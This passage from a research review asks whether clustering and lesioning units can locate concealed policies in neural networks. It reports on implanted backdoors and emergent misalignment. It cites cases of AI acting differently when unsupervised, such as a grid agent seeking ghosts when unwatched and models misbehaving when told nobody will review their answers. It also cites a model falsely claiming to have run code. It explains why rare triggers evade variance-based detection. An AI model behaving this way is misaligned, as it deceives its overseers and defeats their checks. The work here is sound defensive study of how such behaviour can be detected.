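These are the strongest results in favour of private units. Disabling fewer than one unit in 200 removed most of each backdoor and lowered general knowledge scores by at most 3.3 percentage points. The poetry trigger was the hardest to remove from Llama, perhaps because the model has to recognize a style instead of a fixed string.

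This conclusion depends on the scores on ordinary tests. When Yu and colleagues left out the technique that forces each mask to be fully on or off during training, the refusal backdoor also disappeared completely, but the lesion had removed it by destroying the model. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 72.5% to 0%, and accuracy in general knowledge fell to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

Even the successful lesions may have removed only some of the policy's units. The researchers trained a second set of masks to find a circuit that could run the refusal backdoor on its own. This circuit contained 1.7% of the units in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen, about 4 and 38 times as many as the lesions had removed. According to the paper, the units it shares with the cleaned network also make up about 1.7% and 6.8% of the total. If so, nearly all of the circuit's units remain after the lesion that removes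 the backdoor.

This seems to be evidence against the backdoor being separate from normal abilities, though the paper treats it as evidence for that. The removed units may be needed only to override the ordinary answer. The small circuit can't produce an ordinary answer, so it would have nothing to override. In that case, the lesion would have disrupted the choice between the two answers and left most of the other machinery intact. This is a guess, and disabling the removed units and the small circuit separately would help to test it.

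The main experiments also lack a matched random lesion. Lesioning random units would probably not have removed the backdoors so selectively, but a comparison with masks trained for some other purpose would be useful. The researchers trained the masks on triggered prompts, so the experiment shows that a small lesion can disable a known backdoor but doesn't test whether the method can find an unknown one.

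Other studies of implanted backdoors also report a concentrated effect. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the 1% of attention heads with the most concentrated attention focused much more on trigger words than on other words, but only when the model had a backdoor and the trigger was present. This selectivity is consistent with a specialized role in recognition. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) lesioned single heads in the layers that mattered most in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Making one head attend equally to all words lowered the trigger's success by 38% to 60%.

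In Gaperon, by contrast, no head involved in recognition accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. Differences in training methods or in measures may explain the gap. A small change in the model's underlying preference can sharply lower a backdoor's success rate if it makes another answer more likely than the backdoor's.

### Broad misalignment

A backdoor's designer decides exactly what it does, whereas in emergent misalignment a model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour goes on to behave badly in many situations nobody trained it for. For instance, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice can make a model give misaligned answers to questions that have nothing to do with medicine. Emergent misalignment isn't a concealed policy, because it needs no trigger and shows up in answers to ordinary questions.

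In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each model, they computed a direction from the average difference in activity between misaligned and aligned answers. They then transferred the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model to the original and measured how far this moved the original's activity along that direction.

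Three of the 368 candidate heads appeared in the top five for all three models. The researchers tested each model's top five heads by replacing their outputs with those of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned, based on nine questions with 16 answers each.

| Heads replaced | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
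| None | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Five chosen heads | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Five random heads in the same layers | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

The random values are averages over ten sets, and in each model the chosen heads had a larger effect than any of the ten sets. The answers did not become less coherent, and scores on a 30-question mathematics test changed by at most one question. The three shared heads also seem to have similar functions in each model. When Haseeb and Tahir transferred these heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, this restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

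This is good evidence that a few heads contribute a lot to the behaviour, but it doesn't show that they are used only for that behaviour. All five already existed in the original model and presumably had other functions there. Replacing their outputs with the original model's outputs removes what fine-tuning changed and preserves those functions, so ordinary skills should survive even if the heads are used for many tasks. In a smaller check, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero. This reduced the models' preference for misaligned answers much more than zeroing one random set of heads did, but they don't report how it affected ordinary skills.

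The changes also look less compact in features than in heads. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), between 7% and 27% of sparse autoencoder features shifted after aligned or misaligned fine-tuning, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. Most of the 200 features that increased or decreased the most seemed unrelated to alignment, such as those for the structure of a conversation. Features related to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in all the models, while those related to refusal and empathy became weaker. This suggests that fine-tuning changes the strength of existing features, but doesn't show which ones cause the misalignment.

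The location may not be fixed either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized a model during fine-tuning for changing a selected set of features in one layer. This reduced misalignment, but the misalignment returned when training continued. Also blocking additional features, found in the same layer of the misaligned model, reduced it further. So the first set of features contributed to the behaviour but was not its only possible basis.

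Part of what these studies locate may also be a by-product of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work suggested, and it warns that response length and other surface properties can affect the results. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction may capture differences in content or style as well as misalignment.

### Giving a policy its own units

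Training can also force a policy into units chosen in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Gradient Routing* by controlling which weights each training example can change. Normally, an example affects every weight that contributed to the output. Gradient routing multiplies these changes by a mask, which can be 1 to allow a change or 0 to block it. If all examples of one behaviour can change only a reserved group of units, the network should learn the behaviour there, and researchers can later remove it by disabling the group.

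One of their experiments involves something close to a concealed policy. An agent moves through a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond, which it should reach, and a ghost, which it should avoid. The supervisor can check which one the agent reached in only some episodes, and the agent can see whether a square is supervised. In ordinary training, the agent received −1 for reaching a supervised ghost and +1 for reaching the diamond or an unsupervised ghost. It learned to avoid the ghost when supervised and to go to nearby ghosts when unsupervised.

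For the routed version, Cloud and colleagues gave the agent two modules and a third network to combine their outputs. When the supervisor could see that the agent had reached the diamond, only the diamond module learned from the episode. When it could see that the agent had reached the ghost, only the ghost module did. Unsupervised episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers disabled the ghost module, and the agent headed for diamonds even where the supervisor couldn't see it. With 5% supervision, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision.

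The method worked even though most episodes had no label. Once the reserved units have learned something useful from labelled examples, they also contribute on similar unlabelled ones. This reduces the errors there, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing. The researchers call this effect absorption.

However, the rest of a network can come to depend on reserved units. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Disabling these units raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on the targeted biology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief further training repaired most of the general damage. After the model had then relearned from two of the biology texts, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on such texts and 0.03 above it on ordinary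 text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with this dependence by switching off the reserved units whenever the model trained on examples labeled "ordinary", so the rest of the model had to learn to work without them. They used the method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology than models trained on data filtered to exclude biology articles. Reaching that level took about 6% more computation. In a separate test with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, less of it leaked into other units as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though these are all very small models.

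These experiments show that a network can keep a behaviour in dedicated units, but not that it would do so without intervention. They also require labelled examples of the behaviour, which a developer who doesn't know about a policy won't have.

### Are implanted policies unusually compact?

The most serious objection to this evidence is that implanted behaviour may be more compact than a policy that arises in ordinary training. Yu and colleagues trained each backdoor on about 100 triggered examples, updating only a small set of added weights, which favours a small, separate mechanism. So does the behaviour they implanted, because an arbitrary trigger phrase has no other meaning to the model and a preset refusal takes little skill to produce.

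A concealed policy that arose on its own would probably have a more meaningful trigger, such as signs that nobody will check the work. Recognizing those signs would draw on the model's general understanding of its situation, and acting on them might require planning. The model would also have learned the policy alongside everything else, so the policy would have had more opportunity to share units with other abilities.

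The Gaperon trigger partly answers the objection. Its developers planted it during pre-training, so the model learned it together with its ordinary skills. Recognition was spread over many heads and the skill was shared, which supports the objection in one respect, but the trigger's signal still passed through a single position. The trigger is also an arbitrary phrase, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors would reuse existing parts in the same way.

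Refusal learned in ordinary safety training is another comparison, because the researchers who looked for it had not implanted it. Yu and colleagues disabled 0.32% of Llama's units and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.8% to 96.1%. That share of units is within the range for the implanted backdoors. But disabling the refusal units lowered general knowledge scores by 5.5 percentage points and mathematics scores by 5.2, while disabling the backdoor units in the same model lowered general knowledge scores by only 1.5 to 3.3. The number of units that control a behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how separate it is from ordinary skills.

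Refusal is still a favourable case, because developers train it deliberately and declining a request is a simple act. A broader hidden aim would be a harder test. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to uncover it, but a successful audit does not show that the objective has its own units.

On this evidence, a concealed policy that arose from ordinary training would probably share most of its skills with ordinary tasks, and something distinctive would probably mark the choice. It is much less certain whether this distinctive part would be a few units or a direction spread over thousands. None of these studies lesioned a concealed policy that had arisen without being implanted.

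The ordinarily trained agent in Cloud and colleagues' grid would be a good place to start. It learned to go to the ghost when unsupervised because the rewards were incomplete, without being given examples of doing so. The network is small, its trigger is known, and both of its policies are easy to measure. An experimenter could lesion its units one group at a time and check whether removing any group makes the agent go to the diamond when unsupervised without changing its supervised behaviour.

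## Could clustering and lesioning find a concealed policy nobody has seen at work?

No published study appears to have used task-variance clustering and lesioning to find a hidden behaviour the experimenters did not already know about. Any answer is an inference from the networks in which the method works and from experiments that use parts of it.

Several experiments come close to testing this, but on behaviours that are already known or easy to observe. *ADAG* (2026) clusters the units of a language model and zeroes one cluster at a time, on prompts whose answers the researchers know. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) finds modules in networks that learned to navigate. Disabling one module in such a network reduced up and down moves by 91%, and disabling another reduced left and right moves by 42%.

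The nearest case comes from *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers planted a backdoor in a small network that classifies records of internet traffic as benign or malicious. The network classified traffic as benign if a certain field had the value 66 instead of the usual 62 to 64. The researchers then clustered the records, not the units, by how much each input field contributed to the network's output. All 3,233 records in one cluster had the value 66. After the researchers cut the weights from that field that the network used for this cluster, accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger rose from 5% to 91%.

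However, their method only works if the data contain the trigger. They put it in 1% of the data, and it made up about 8% of the records in the two clusters they compared. Someone looking for an unknown policy can't count on having its trigger in their data.

### Three starting points

How much the method could do depends on what the experimenter already knows.

| Known in advance | What to cluster | What to lesion | What would count as success |
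|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and behaviour | Units, by their activity with and without the trigger | Clusters that respond to the trigger | The policy disappears and ordinary tasks are unaffected |
| Behaviour only | Units, by their activity in many situations where the behaviour might occur | Clusters active in only a few of those situations | The lesion weakens the tendency towards the behaviour, or the cluster leads to the trigger |
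| Neither | Units, by their activity on ordinary inputs | Clusters with no known role | The cluster leads to an input that produces unexpected behaviour, and the lesion stops it |

If the experimenter knows both the trigger and the behaviour, this is an ordinary lesion experiment with one extra condition. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) reports such an experiment, though without clustering. A trigger word made small language models produce negative text, and replacing the output of any one MLP block with its average removed this effect. This kind of experiment can locate a policy only after researchers have discovered that it exists.

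An experimenter who only suspects a behaviour can describe it but can't produce it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* offers a method for this situation. The researchers trained five models that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious risks. Ten methods of provoking the behaviours without the trigger worked no better on these models than on clean ones. The researchers then trained each model on 450 open examples of its behaviour, but let only a small random share of the weights change. With 5% of the weights, the models that already had the behaviour learned faster than the clean ones to show it everywhere.

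The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Training 5% of the added weights brought this behaviour to 64% of the level reached by training all of them. An extensive search had found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, and for these behaviours the figure was 0%.

This could be a way to score lesions without the trigger, although it is untested. An experimenter would lesion a cluster, repeat the limited training and check whether the model learns the suspected behaviour as slowly as a clean model. The model should still learn unrelated behaviours at its usual speed. Otherwise, the lesion may just have made learning harder in general.

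If the experimenter knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, only ordinary inputs are available. Both halves of the method then run into trouble.

### How a rare trigger disappears from the variance

Suppose that a unit has an activity of 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If a share p of the inputs in a task contains the trigger, the unit's variance in that task is

variance = p(1 − p)

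| Share of inputs with the trigger | Variance | Above the cut-off of 0.001? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000999 | no |
| Half | 0.25 | yes |
| All | 0 | no |

If 1 input in 1,000 contains the trigger, the unit's task variance falls just below the cut-off that Yang and colleagues used, so their procedure would drop it. If half the inputs contain the trigger, the unit is easy to find, but an experimenter would have to know the trigger to arrange this. Treating triggered inputs as a separate task would make the unit's activity constant within each task, so the procedure would still exclude it, just as it excludes units that respond only to the rule.

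In such a separate task, clustering would be more likely to pick up the units that carry out the policy, because their activity probably depends on the details of the input. It would miss the unit that marks the choice between the policies, which is also the part most likely to be distinctive.

The exact cut-off matters less than this example may suggest. It applies to the sum of a unit's variances over all tasks, so if 1 input in 1,000 contains the trigger in each of twenty tasks, the sum is about 0.02 and the unit passes. But dividing its variances by the largest one then gives 1 for every task, so the unit would seem to serve all tasks equally.

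The sample may also contain no triggered inputs. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is triggered, there is a 77% chance that a sample of 256 examples per task, the size that Yang, Ganichev and colleagues used, has none for a given task. A larger sample reduces this risk, but the variance stays just as small.

The signal is harder to detect if it is spread equally over 1,000 units, because each unit's variance is then only 0.00025 even if half the inputs contain the trigger.

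### Why the lesion may show nothing

A lesion can only reveal what a unit does if the test includes the relevant behaviour. If a concealed policy has its own units and never appears in the test, removing those units changes no score, so they look like units that do nothing. If the policy shares units with ordinary tasks, removing them lowers some scores, but the experimenter will naturally conclude that the units serve only those tasks.

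Lesioning a cluster often has no effect, so a lack of effect is not a useful warning sign of a concealed policy. *ADAG* found that disabling most clusters had little effect on the model's top answers, even on the prompts under study. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) describes one way this can happen. Several attention heads may be active together because they all add a similar signal, which the rest of the network then cancels out.

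### Could the method be repaired?

One fix is to examine the units that are inactive on all known tasks instead of dropping them. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried something similar on networks that recognized faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, each with an implanted backdoor. They measured the average activity of each unit in one late layer on ordinary inputs, then removed units one at a time, starting with the least active.

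Removing the first units changed nothing, because they were used for neither the ordinary task nor the backdoor. Removing more units disabled the backdoor, and ordinary accuracy fell only after that. The researchers stopped when accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. By then, the trigger's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

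This result is more encouraging for removing a concealed policy than for discovering one. The backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units were removed, and ordinary accuracy barely changed when they did, so someone who didn't know the trigger would not have noticed the failure. Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can train a network to use the same units for the backdoor and the ordinary task.

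A policy that nobody implanted may be even less likely to depend on silent units. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found triggers that worked on image models even though nobody had planted them. Removing quiet units and retraining made no difference to one class of these triggers, which, according to the paper, exploit features the models learned from normal data.

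To find out what a silent unit does, an experimenter has to make it active. The experimenter can search for inputs that activate it. This resembles trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to the input that sets off its backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They also consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models, because these models accept too many possible texts. The experimenter can instead set the unit's activity by hand, but this may not reproduce the policy. In the *LLM Forensics* experiment, artificially adding features that helped the model write French rarely made it write French.

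A second fix is to compare average activity as well as variance. The unit in the example averages 1 on triggered inputs and 0 on the others, so the experimenter can find it by this comparison if the two kinds of input have already been separated. If they are mixed, the average is only 0.001. The unit's maximum activity would be more useful, because it is 1 if the sample contains even one triggered input. The experimenter could then read the inputs that produced each unit's maximum. This takes little work and seems worth doing, but it would also pick out every unit with a rare but harmless function.

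Searching for subspaces would help with policies spread over many units. But the search in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* relied on the correct answers for both tasks, or on pairs of inputs that shared one property and differed in another. An equivalent search for a concealed policy would need examples of the policy. Without them, one could look for directions along which activity varies a lot, but a rare trigger would add little to that variance too.

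### Comparing a model with a clean one

The most promising repair is to compare the model before and after a training stage, or with another model believed to be clean. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a method that requires neither the trigger nor the behaviour:

1. Take a clean model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
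2. Give both models a different set of prompts and measure how much their activity differs on each.
3. Rank the prompts by this difference and read those at the top.

The clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour from the ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to include the trigger. The two models should therefore differ most where the suspect model does something unusual.

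One of the suspects quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts. A group that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsessive tone scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and a group about obsession with some fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. An experimenter could therefore find the topic without using the exact trigger.

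The dilution example uses a unit that is either fully on or fully off, which is the worst case. A unit that responds to a meaningful trigger may also respond partly to related inputs, which are more common than the trigger itself. An arbitrary password has no related inputs, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find one from ordinary prompts alone.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The signal for political censorship was much weaker than for implanted backdoors, and in one Chinese model, DeepSeek-7B, the relevant trigger prompts scored only 0.85 standard deviations above the benign average. The method also needs a clean model for comparison, which may not exist if the policy arose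 in the first stage of training.

Haselhorst and colleagues' ranking could supply the inputs that clustering and lesioning lack, although they did not cluster or lesion units themselves. The experimenter could treat the top-ranked prompts as an additional task and measure each unit's variance and average activity on them. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of the clean model, each unit also has a counterpart in the clean model, so the experimenter could cluster units by how much their profiles changed. Many of the changes would be unrelated to a concealed policy, though.

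### Innocent explanations

Suppose a search finds a cluster that is inactive on every known task and can be removed without measurable harm. A concealed policy would explain this, but so would several ordinary possibilities.

| Explanation | Why the units look suspicious | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A rare language | The tests are all in English | Test other languages |
| A rare format | The tests contain no chess notation, for example | Find inputs that activate the units |
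| Refusal | The tests contain nothing the model should refuse | Add harmful requests |
| An accidental shortcut | The model relies on a coincidence in its training data | Vary the suspected feature on its own |
| No function | The units are silent on everything | Set their activity by hand |

The example of a rare language is realistic. The Chinese units that Armstrong and colleagues disabled in Mistral-7B hardly mattered for English, so someone who tested the model only in English would have found thousands of units with no apparent purpose.

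Refusals can also distort a comparison between models. Two models that went through separate safety training often refuse in different ways, so prompts about sensitive subjects may rank highly even if nobody has tampered with either model. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish such differences in refusal from a planted behaviour.

Accidental shortcuts are harder to dismiss because they can be dangerous too. Reese and colleagues describe a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit such a "natural trojan" much like a planted one. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting, and they leave that decision to someone who knows the subject.

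A cluster that processes Chinese and a cluster that produces a secret loyalty could have the same profile, so the experimenter can't identify a concealed policy from the units alone. The experimenter has to find an input that activates the cluster, see what the model does and judge whether its developers would have wanted that. Even then, it may remain unclear whether anyone intended the behaviour.

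### A blind trial

A blind trial could show whether the method can find concealed policies, and similar trials have been run before. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four teams in the experiment by Marks and colleagues found the hidden objective without being told what it was. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models to find out which were deliberately underperforming. The researchers say that one team and ten models are too few to estimate detection rates. They also explored several of the more promising techniques only after the answers were known.

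People can't repeat a blind test once they have learned the answers. Clustering and lesioning could avoid this problem because a fixed program can do both, and it can start afresh with every model. Small recurrent networks are also cheap to train, so a trial could use hundreds of them:

1. The organizers train softplus networks on the twenty tasks. Half also learn a concealed policy, such as reversing the response in Go when a faint pattern appears on the second ring.
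2. Each of these networks has a clean twin with the same starting weights and the same number of training trials. The twin sees the pattern equally often but always learns the correct response.
3. Some additional clean networks learn a rare but harmless task, to test whether the method mistakes it for a concealed policy.
4. The analysts settle their procedure in advance, using practice networks with other triggers. They then receive the test networks in random order, without knowing how many have a policy.
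5. They flag or clear each network and name the units they suspect.
6. The organizers lesion those units, and matched random ones, on trials with and without the trigger.

The last step solves the problem of lesions that show nothing, because the organizers can produce the behaviour that the analysts never saw.

The clean twins need particular care. In the experiments with limited-parameter finetuning, the models with hidden behaviours trained on about 7,200 examples each and their controls on about 3,600, so a method could in principle tell them apart by the amount of training instead of the behaviour.

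The trial should report two numbers:

miss rate = networks with a policy that the analysts cleared / all networks with a policy

false-alarm rate = clean networks that the analysts flagged / all clean networks

Even a low false-alarm rate could make most alarms false, because concealed policies may be rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have one, and that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 10%. The analysts would correctly flag 9 models but also flag 99 clean ones, so only about 8% of the alarms would be real.

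The number of networks matters as well. If analysts miss none of ten policies, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With 60 policies and no misses, that upper limit falls to about 5%. Both figures assume that the policies differ from one another, since 60 copies of the same backdoor would mostly show how well the method finds that backdoor.

The analysts should also try simpler methods on the same networks, such as testing many unusual inputs or flagging any network with unusually high maximum activities. If these do equally well, the clusters add nothing.

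Later rounds could use tanh networks, whose computations don't line up with units, and then language models. These rounds should also include policies that arose in different ways, for example during pre-training or from incomplete rewards, as in the grid with the ghost. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on implanted behaviours can vary significantly with how the model was trained and may not transfer to behaviours that arise naturally.

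A failure in the first round would be more informative than a success, because softplus networks form the clearest clusters. If the method misses concealed policies in them, it is unlikely to find them in a language model.
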